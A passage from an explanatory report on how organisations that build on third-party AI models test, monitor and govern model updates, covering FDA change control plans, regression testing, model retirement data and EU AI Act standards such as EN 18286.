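Suppose the hospital operates on 10,000 patients a year, and the recalibration moves 500 of them from the high-risk group to the low-risk group. One in ten of the 500 later deteriorates. If C catches 95% of deteriorating patients with its sensitive setting and 85% with the other, it would have missed two or three of these 50 patients before the recalibration and will miss seven or eight after it. A's new scores may be right, but C's designers chose its settings for the old ones.

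The vendor of A may not know that C exists, and the vendor of C has no reason to look for a problem. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) proposes that notices of changes, like other information, go between parties that have direct contracts with each other. If the vendors in this example have contracts only with the hospital, the hospital would have to pass the notices along.

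The hospital is also the only party that can test the whole chain. Before accepting the update, it could run last year's patients through both versions of A, feed each set of scores to B and C, and count how many doses and alarms change. For this test, it needs a record of which system uses which output and of the range of inputs each vendor tested.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

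The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed procedure for planned changes. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets it instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application.

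The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the three parts that the December 2024 version set out. The examples in the table are hypothetical and concern a ward alarm like System C.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of Modifications | Each change, the reason for it, how often it will happen, whether software makes it automatically, and whether all sites receive the same version | Retrain once a year on new patients of the kind the alarm already covers, with one version for all hospitals |
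| Modification Protocol | The data, the retraining method, tests with pass marks set in advance, and the procedure for releasing the update and informing users | Catch at least 90% of deteriorating patients, overall and among those over 75, in hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Impact Assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and how the tests deal with the risks | Retraining could increase false alarms, so the protocol also sets a maximum for them |

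The 2024 edition lists three types of change that may be suitable. A manufacturer might improve performance by retraining on new data from the same population. It might allow the device to accept new inputs, such as images from another make of scanner. Or it might adapt the device to a subgroup of the patients already covered, once there is enough data on them.

After making the change, the manufacturer runs the tests in the protocol and compares the results with the pass marks. If the new version passes, the manufacturer records the result, updates the labelling where necessary and releases the version. If it fails, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

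A plan should contain only a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test and that maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. The device must keep its intended use. Changing the plan, or making a significant change outside it, generally requires a new application. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally unlawful. The August 2025 edition also includes a flowchart for deciding whether a change falls within the plan (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

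The FDA also guards against gradual drift. Many manufacturers obtain clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the FDA-cleared version as it was before any changes were made under the plan.

### Planning for another company's changes

The FDA intends its recommendations to apply broadly to AI-enabled devices, so they could cover a device built on a general-purpose model. But the 2024 edition defines training data as the data a device's manufacturer uses to build its model, including to set the weights, which fits a company that trains its own model. A company that builds a device on someone else's model would struggle with each part of the plan.

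The company cannot describe a change that the upstream developer has not yet made or may never explain, and it cannot set out how the developer will collect data or retrain. The risks would also be hard to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families and found that no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, could identify which answers would get worse. Replacing the base model also does not clearly fit any of the FDA's three types of change, though the FDA says its list is not complete.

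A manufacturer under the FDA's scheme can decide not to make a change it has planned, but the ranking company cannot keep using its model once the developer retires it, because every request will then fail. If the replacement misses the pass marks, the company has to fix the tool before the retirement date, find another model or stop selling the tool.

A company could still write a plan around its own tests instead of the contents of the change. The plan would name the product's task, the test cases, the pass marks and what happens if no available model passes. This would work best for a narrow task whose errors are easy to detect, such as copying medicines from a record. The company would have to ask the FDA whether the plan is specific enough, and the agency encourages early discussion. The discharge company's position is easier because it can finish testing a new base model before adopting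 it.

### A workable control loop

A company can manage most of these changes by repeating a routine after every update. The first step is to hold the version fixed. An API customer can request a model by its dated name, if the developer offers one, and a company that has the weights can store them with the prompt, settings and surrounding software. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends recording the model's name and the time of each test, since a hosted model may change without a new name.

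The company also keeps a regression test set, a fixed collection of cases for comparing each new version with the old one. Chishti and colleagues suggest starting with written rules for how the model must behave, grouping the tests by risk, and blocking an update if any group misses its threshold. In their example of a coding assistant, at least 95% of database tests must pass, but every answer in a structured format must be valid. They admit that they set these thresholds by intuition and that nobody yet knows how to show that such a test set covers enough.

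The rules for the ranking tool should include behaviour the company has never had to ask for, such as citing the CV in each reason the tool gives. Xu and Wu's results show why each case needs several runs.

Releasing a new version in stages limits the harm from anything the tests miss. The ranking company could have the new version score live applications for two weeks while recruiters see only the old scores, and then use it just for new vacancies. The hospital could again start with a single ward. CERRE warns that testing an updated high-risk system on live users might count as deploying a modified system, which could require a new assessment. Keeping the new scores out of real decisions reduces both that legal risk and the risk to applicants.

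After release, the company runs a small part of the test set on a schedule. The number of cases depends on the smallest shift that matters. If *s* is the standard deviation of the change in score from case to case, and *m* is the number of cases, then:

standard error of the average change = s / √m

In Sunkavalli's study, the smallest value of *s* was 47 points. With 20 essays, the standard error would be about 10.5 points, so a shift of 133 points would be obvious, but a shift of 19 points would not. With 100 essays, the standard error would be 4.7 points, and a 19-point shift would be about four standard errors. Sunkavalli's tests gave similar results, with 20 essays enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, and about 100 needed for the smallest change, of 19 points.

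Fixed test cases stay the same when the users change, so the company also needs live data to detect that change. Using both helps the company find the cause of a problem.

| What the ranking company sees | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the fixed CVs shift | The model or its hosting has changed | Stop relying on new scores and return to the previous version |
| Live scores shift but the fixed CVs do not | Applicants or job descriptions have changed | Have recruiters check a sample of the new CVs |
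| Recruiters override fewer scores, and neither set shifts | Recruiters may be relying on the tool more | Ask them to score some CVs before they see the tool's score |
| The software cannot read more than 1 in 1,000 answers | The output format has changed | Send those applications to a person |

The company should set these triggers before release, so that nobody has to argue about a limit while the tool is failing. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a way to detect changes in a hosted model from its generated text alone. It cannot establish why a product has begun to misbehave, but it can help developers decide where to look first. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, which would suspend an AI agent as soon as its provider releases a new model version and reinstate it only after fresh validation. A hospital can follow this rule for discharge letters, because doctors can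 write them by hand for a few days.

Rollback means returning to the last version that passed. The discharge company can reload its stored copy within minutes. The ranking company can roll back only while the upstream developer still offers the old version, so it also needs a second tested model or a manual process. The software should stop visibly when the model fails. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports a case from the code-sharing site GitHub in which an app for identifying dog breeds hid the failure and answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

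Customers should report faults to the model's developer. Chishti and colleagues point out that a customer usually cannot tell whether new weights, a new safety policy, a hosting fault or chance caused a change in the model's behaviour, whereas the developer can check. A useful report includes the exact model name, the prompt and settings, the date, and how often the fault appears in repeated runs of the old and new versions. The hospital or company would replace any personal details with invented ones and confirm that the fault still occurs.

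### How many organisations do this

The best evidence on ordinary practice suggests that developers often replace retired models late and rarely mention testing when they do. Kim searched GitHub for code changes that moved software off retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement. Among moves away from models that had since been shut down, an estimated 82% came after the shutdown date. Only 4.5% of the developers' notes on the matched changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression test.

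In a sample that two people checked by hand, 40% of the late changes were repairs to working products, 45% were planned changes with no reported fault, and the rest were tidying up. The 82% therefore does not mean that four in five products broke. Some developers may also have tested without saying so. Public code on GitHub includes many small projects, so hospital suppliers may do better, although popular projects were as late as unpopular ones.

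Longer notice seems to help. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it was closing one service, 13% of changes came late, compared with 86% to 98% for three Anthropic models with 60 to 76 days' notice. But customers of that service had to rewrite their code, which may have encouraged them to plan. For an OpenAI model with six months' notice, 97% of changes were late. Products with fine-tuned models needed the most work, with a median of 693 added lines of code, compared with six for products that only used prompts.

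Some companies do replace models carefully. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint's products face a forced model change like this roughly every 12 months. The team first removed candidate models that failed its checks on privacy, bias, licensing and cost, then two that could not reliably produce the required format. It compared the rest with the old model on correct answers, refusals, speed and style.

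An AI judge marked the answers, and the team measured the judge's own errors against human marking. On Verint's internal questions, the judge accepted about 90.5% of correct answers but also 37.5% of wrong ones. In its simplest form, the correction is:

true share correct = (share accepted − 0.375) / (0.905 − 0.375)

If the judge accepted 80% of the old model's answers and 85% of the new model's, the true figures would be about 80% and 90%. The real improvement would be nearly twice the apparent one, and any sampling error would grow in the same proportion. Casey and colleagues therefore used a statistical method that includes this uncertainty in the result, and rejected models that were not clearly better than the old one. They chose a Qwen model for most uses and an Amazon model for those that involve reading files.

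Three ways of rewriting the prompt for the Amazon model produced no clear overall improvement, and one automatic rewrite reduced accuracy on a public test by about three points. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) likewise recommends running the full test set after any model update, even a minor one.

Verint had a large product, two years of experience with it and staff to mark the answers. A small recruitment software company may have none of these. An employer that buys from such a company can ask when it last ran a regression test, what the results were, and what it would do if its model became unavailable in 60 days.

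## What the standards require and where they fall short

An employer that wants to know how its supplier tests each new model could ask the supplier to comply with a standard instead of writing its own questions. A standard is a document that sets out a way of doing something, agreed by experts working through a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it.

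Standards serve four purposes. Some define terms, as ISO/IEC 22989 does for AI. Management and process standards describe how an organisation should work, including who is responsible, what staff record and when they review it. Product standards set properties that the product must have. For instance, IEC 60601-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), limits the current that can leak from medical equipment into a patient. Test-method standards explain how to measure something, often without setting a pass mark. For example, ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes ways to measure how well a machine-learning system sorts items into categories, but sets no minimum accuracy.

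Almost everything written so far for organisations that reuse a base model concerns process. Besides ISO and IEC standards, the main documents are the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from NIST, the US government's standards institute; a profile that adapts the framework to general-purpose models; and a new European standard, EN 18286.

| Document | Type | What it means for someone reusing a model | Edition |
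|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system | Have a process for choosing and overseeing suppliers | 2023 |
| NIST framework | Voluntary guidance | Monitor pretrained models and plan for their failure | 1.0 (2023), under revision |
| NIST generative AI profile | Voluntary guidance | Reassess risks after fine-tuning or adding retrieval | 2024 |
| Berkeley profile | Voluntary guidance, mainly for upstream developers | Take on the tasks you are best placed to do | 1.1 (2025) |
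| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety process for road vehicles | Derive requirements for the AI from the vehicle's hazards | 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Technical report without requirements | Decide whether known safety methods can cover the model | 2024 |
| IEC 62304 | Process for medical software | Identify, specify and track outside software | 2006, amended 2015 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for the EU AI Act | Manage suppliers, data and changes | 2026 |

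### Managing a supplier's model

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits an organisation uses to control its work on AI. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. An outside body can certify the management system.

One control requires the organisation to divide responsibilities clearly among itself, its suppliers and its customers. Another requires a process to ensure that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI. The accompanying guidance says the organisation should require suppliers to correct components that do not perform as intended. The company behind the ranking tool could easily write a procedure for choosing a base model and record why it chose this one. It would find it harder to make the upstream developer correct a fault, because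 a small customer on standard terms has little power to insist.

NIST's framework is more specific about models. It groups risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists outcomes under each. These include monitoring the pretrained models an organisation uses as part of its regular maintenance, and having a contingency plan for failures in high-risk third-party systems or data. NIST's generative AI profile, published in July 2024, recommends reassessing risks after fine-tuning or adding retrieval, and whenever a third party's model is put to a use that the first tests did not cover. It also recommends documenting how the organisation adapted the model.

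This advice fits the evidence on fine-tuning well, and a company that followed it would probably find that its model no longer refused some requests it used to refuse. But the profile does not specify how large a drop in refusals is acceptable, and companies cannot be certified for following the advice.

NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It is unclear how much this will change the framework's advice on harmful bias, the part a recruitment company needs most.

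Two newer NIST drafts would help downstream developers more directly. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes templates for public documentation, which NIST plans to revise and then pass to a standards organisation. Common templates would make base models easier to compare before choosing one. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the other draft, a four-stage method for organisations to build tests around their own aims. The comment periods for both drafts closed in the autumn.

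The Berkeley profile by Barrett and colleagues builds on NIST's framework and is written mainly for upstream developers. Its most useful idea for the value chain is that an organisation should take responsibility for a task if it has enough information and capability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the chain. Under this rule, the upstream developer would test how fine-tuning affects refusals, and the ranking company would test the model on CVs.

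Some tasks need knowledge that neither company has alone. Suppose the tool marks down applicants who took time off to care for a relative. The ranking company can see the pattern, but only the upstream developer can inspect the model, and the developer has no reason to look. The rule assigns part of the task to each company but does not ensure that they talk to each other.

Barrett and colleagues also want upstream developers to consider whether a model could cause severe harm through correlated failures across several high-stakes fields. A hospital or an employer sees only its own failures, so the upstream developer is better placed to assess this risk. However, the profile does not claim to provide all the guidance a particular application needs.

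### Safety standards for products that contain AI

The car, machinery and medical industries already have detailed safety standards, some of which now cover AI. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. A PAS (publicly available specification) is quicker to produce than a full international standard. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers start from hazards to the vehicle's occupants and other road users, derive requirements for the AI component, control the data used to develop it, analyse how it could fail, and write an argument that it is safe enough.

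A carmaker that buys a closed language model can carry out the specification's first steps and its last one. It cannot control the training data, and its failure analysis can only examine the text that goes into and comes out of the model. The specification works best for a component such as a pedestrian detector, which engineers train for the vehicle on images they selected.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024, addresses functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as a sensor that stops a press when a hand enters it. It sorts AI technologies into three classes:

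- In Class I, engineers can apply existing functional safety standards.
- In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers know other methods that can make up the difference.
- In Class III, they know of no sufficient set of methods.

TR 5469 also distinguishes uses by how much the safety function depends on the AI. A large language model probably belongs in Class III, since nobody can specify its behaviour fully or trace a failure to its cause. The practical response is to keep the model out of the safety function, for example by leaving the discharge tool's medicine check to ordinary software. As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements, so no company can claim to comply with it. ISO and IEC have been working on ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification that builds on the report and includes requirements.

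The closest existing match to the problem of a borrowed model is in IEC 62304, the standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. It would apply to the discharge company's tool if that tool counted as a medical device. The standard defines "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, as software that is generally available but was not made for the device, or older software without adequate development records. An operating system is a typical example, and a downloaded base model also fits the definition.

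For software whose failure could cause injury, the manufacturer must meet several requirements for each SOUP item. The table shows how four of them apply to the base model.

| Requirement for SOUP | How the discharge company could meet it | What goes wrong with a base model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the item and its exact version | Store the weights with a digital fingerprint | Little, though a model behind an API is harder to pin down |
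| Specify what it must do and how well | Require it to copy each current medicine correctly | No specification covers every possible input |
| Check the supplier's published list of faults | Search the model's documentation and change log | The supplier may publish no such list |
| Plan for updates and obsolescence | Keep a test set and a tested replacement | A new version may fail in unrelated ways |

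The third requirement is the weakest because it covers only lists that the supplier has published. If the upstream developer publishes nothing, the discharge company has nothing to check and can move on. Fine-tuning is also a difficulty because the company has changed the outside component and cannot treat the result purely as someone else's software. Even so, these requirements would give a small company a sensible minimum for any base model, including one in a product that is not a medical device.

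### The European standards programme

The EU uses standards differently from the United States. Its product laws set general requirements, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", and leave the technical detail to European standards. The European Commission asks a recognised standards body to write them. Experts draft the text, the public comments on it, and national standards bodies vote on it. The Commission then checks the published standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

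Citation gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a system that complies with a cited standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements unless the authorities prove otherwise. For example, if the ranking company follows a cited standard on model updates, an authority that doubts its handling of them has to show what is wrong. Without a cited standard to follow, the company has to show that its own method is good enough. The presumption covers only the AI Act, so a rejected applicant could still bring a discrimination claim.

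In May 2023 the Commission asked two linked standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten aspects of high-risk systems: risk management, data, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The bodies missed both deadlines that the European Parliament records, the first in April 2025 and the revised one in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC had already told Euronews (2025) in April that the work would run into 2026, partly to ensure consensus.

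One standard, EN 18286, is now complete. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of providers of high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication later that month. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, so complying with it now gives a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers.

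CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *prEN 18286*, has clauses on testing, data management, the supply chain, changes to the system, monitoring after release and serious incidents. It defines quality as meeting the regulatory requirements, whereas ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, includes customers' expectations. Medical device companies can build the draft's requirements into their existing quality systems.

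A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot use it in place of EN 18286. The European Commission found that the international standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality system the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. An annex to the draft shows which parts of the two standards correspond, which should save certified companies some work.

The remaining standards are still in development. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported on their progress in July, when each was still labelled "prEN", meaning a draft.

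| Draft | Subject | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public consultation until 20 August |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Consultation finished, vote to follow |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
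| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |

EN 18286 took about a year to go from public consultation to citation. If the standards on bias and data went out for consultation in September 2026 as planned and took equally long, the Commission would cite them around September 2027. The ranking company would then have under three months to adopt them before its duties begin on 2 December 2027. These standards could easily take longer, because EN 18286 is a quality-management standard and could draw on ISO 9001, while there is no equally settled model for measuring bias.

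In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to speed up European standard-setting and give smaller companies more say, as EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported. Faster work could make it harder for outsiders to see who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, has already complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting and that the experts' employers are not public.

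In its reply, the European Commission described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on the AI committee but did not draft the text. The Commission had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It accepts that it must monitor the process closely and check the results, as the EU's highest court ruled in 2016. On 27 November 2026, the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

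The complaint matters especially to downstream developers. A clause on what a provider should obtain from its suppliers could save the ranking company months of negotiation or not help it at all, so the company has an interest in knowing whether the people who drafted the clause work for suppliers.

### Why the Code of Practice gives no presumption

All of this work concerns high-risk systems. The Act also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the European Parliament found that the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. The Commission instead refers model providers to the Code of Practice, which it describes as a similar practical tool.

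Harmonised standards and the Code differ in legal effect because they are made and approved differently. The Act attaches the presumption of conformity only to standards that the Commission has requested from a recognised standards body and cited in the Official Journal. Independent experts drafted the Code in a process that the AI Office organised, and the Commission endorsed it without following those steps, so it does not carry the presumption. Under Article 53(4), a model provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published.

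A provider that follows the Code therefore has a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the Commission does not have to presume that it does. This may matter little to providers while the Commission remains willing to accept the Code. The larger problem for the ranking company is that no standard specifies what a useful description of a base model contains, so two suppliers could both follow the Code and give the company documentation that it cannot compare.

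A reasonable argument for delaying a standard is that researchers are still working out how to test these models, and writing one too early could lock in weak methods. But experts could standardise simpler matters now, such as how to name a version, list known faults or state which languages and document lengths the developer tested.

### Data governance for the ranking tool

Under Article 10 of the Act, a downstream developer that provides a high-risk system must train, validate and test it on data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. The developer must also examine the data for bias, record where it came from and how staff prepared it, and identify any gaps.

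Article 10(6), in the 2024 text, limits these requirements to test data when a system's development does not involve training an AI model. The ranking company could argue that this describes its tool, since it only wrote a prompt. If that argument held, no one would have to show that the training data was suitable for ranking job applicants. A regulator could reply that the scores come from a trained model, whoever trained it. That reading would make the company answer for data it has never seen.

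| Part of the requirement | What the ranking company can show | What only the upstream developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Where it obtained its test CVs, and with whose permission | Which texts about jobs and applicants the model learned from |
| Preparation | Who judged the test CVs, and by what criteria | Who rated the model's answers in later training, and what they preferred |
| Representativeness | How closely the test CVs match the employer's applicants | How well the training data covers each language, occupation and group |
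| Bias | Differences in scores between groups | Whether a difference began in pre-training or in later training |
| Gaps | Kinds of CV it could not find enough of | What the developer's filters removed |

The middle column is worth a good deal if the company has enough data. Suppose recruiters see every applicant who scores above a fixed mark, and that 30% of men and 24% of women do. The ratio is 0.8, the four-fifths level in the US guidance on selection rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about this many test CVs for each group:

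n ≈ 7.84 × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76] / (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 850

With 50 CVs per group, it would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting it. It would also need enough CVs to test each type of job separately.

If the test finds a difference, the last column becomes relevant. The company can change its prompt, but a fix that works on one model may fail on another. The upstream developer must supply a description of its training data, but this may not reveal the cause, because "publicly available web pages" would be an accurate description.

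EN 18286 cannot close this gap, because the company could have an excellent procedure for requesting information from suppliers and still receive no answer. The standards on data and bias may clarify what evidence is enough when the provider did not train the model, and they should address that case directly because it will be common. Until the Commission cites those standards, the company has no presumption of conformity for Article 10, even if it follows EN 18286 perfectly.

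### Certifying the process or the product

People who defend process standards for AI can argue that models change faster than standards are written. The Commission took 41 months to get from its first request to its first cited standard. Verint, which has to replace its models about once a year, would have gone through three in that time. A 2023 standard that required a specific benchmark score would now describe models that few people use, while a requirement to retest after every change, against limits set beforehand, would still make sense.

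Process standards also work across very different products. Testing for a wrong dose differs from testing for an overlooked licence, but both companies need someone to identify hazards, approve changes and investigate complaints. Aviation offers some support for process standards, since regulators there judge software partly by how engineers developed it, and the accident record Bloomfield and Rushby describe suggests that this works well.

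ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting and helped with EN 18286, sees a benefit for the public as well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the standard turns the law into practical processes that others can verify, which should better protect people from unsafe or unfair AI.

A verified process can still produce a bad product. For example, the ranking company could decide that the tool may overlook a qualification in up to 10% of CVs, measure a rate of 9%, have a manager sign the result and repeat the test each year. It could also check for bias with 50 CVs per group and find none. An auditor who checks only that the company has procedures and follows them could pass all of this, even though about one applicant in eleven loses credit for a qualification.

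The aviation comparison also offers limited reassurance, because aircraft engineers can trace each requirement to code that people wrote for it, and nobody can do this with the weights of a base model. Process evidence is most convincing where experience has shown that the process works, and there is little such experience with AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, an update to the international survey of the science, found that how well current safeguards prevent harm is often uncertain and varies over time and between applications. A company can therefore install every recommended safeguard, document it carefully and still not know how much safer its product is.

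This objection is the stronger one for an employer or hospital choosing a tool. A certificate is some evidence that the supplier will notice and respond to a model change, which many developers seem not to do. But it does not give an error rate, so the buyer also needs the test results, including the exact model version, how the supplier chose the test cases, how many there were, and the upper limit on the failure rate that the results support.

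A process standard could require suppliers to give buyers these figures without setting a pass mark, so it would not go out of date with each new model. Test-method standards would help make the figures comparable, but two recruitment companies that each chose their own CVs could still report rates that are not comparable. An independent laboratory with a private set of CVs could compare them fairly, provided it replaced the CVs often enough to prevent developers from training on them.

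Product standards are already feasible for some narrow tasks. For example, experts could agree that software that copies medicines into a letter must make fewer than 1 error in 1,000 entries, and a laboratory could confirm this if it tested about 3,000 independent entries and found no errors. Ranking job applicants is much harder to standardise because recruiters disagree about who should come first.
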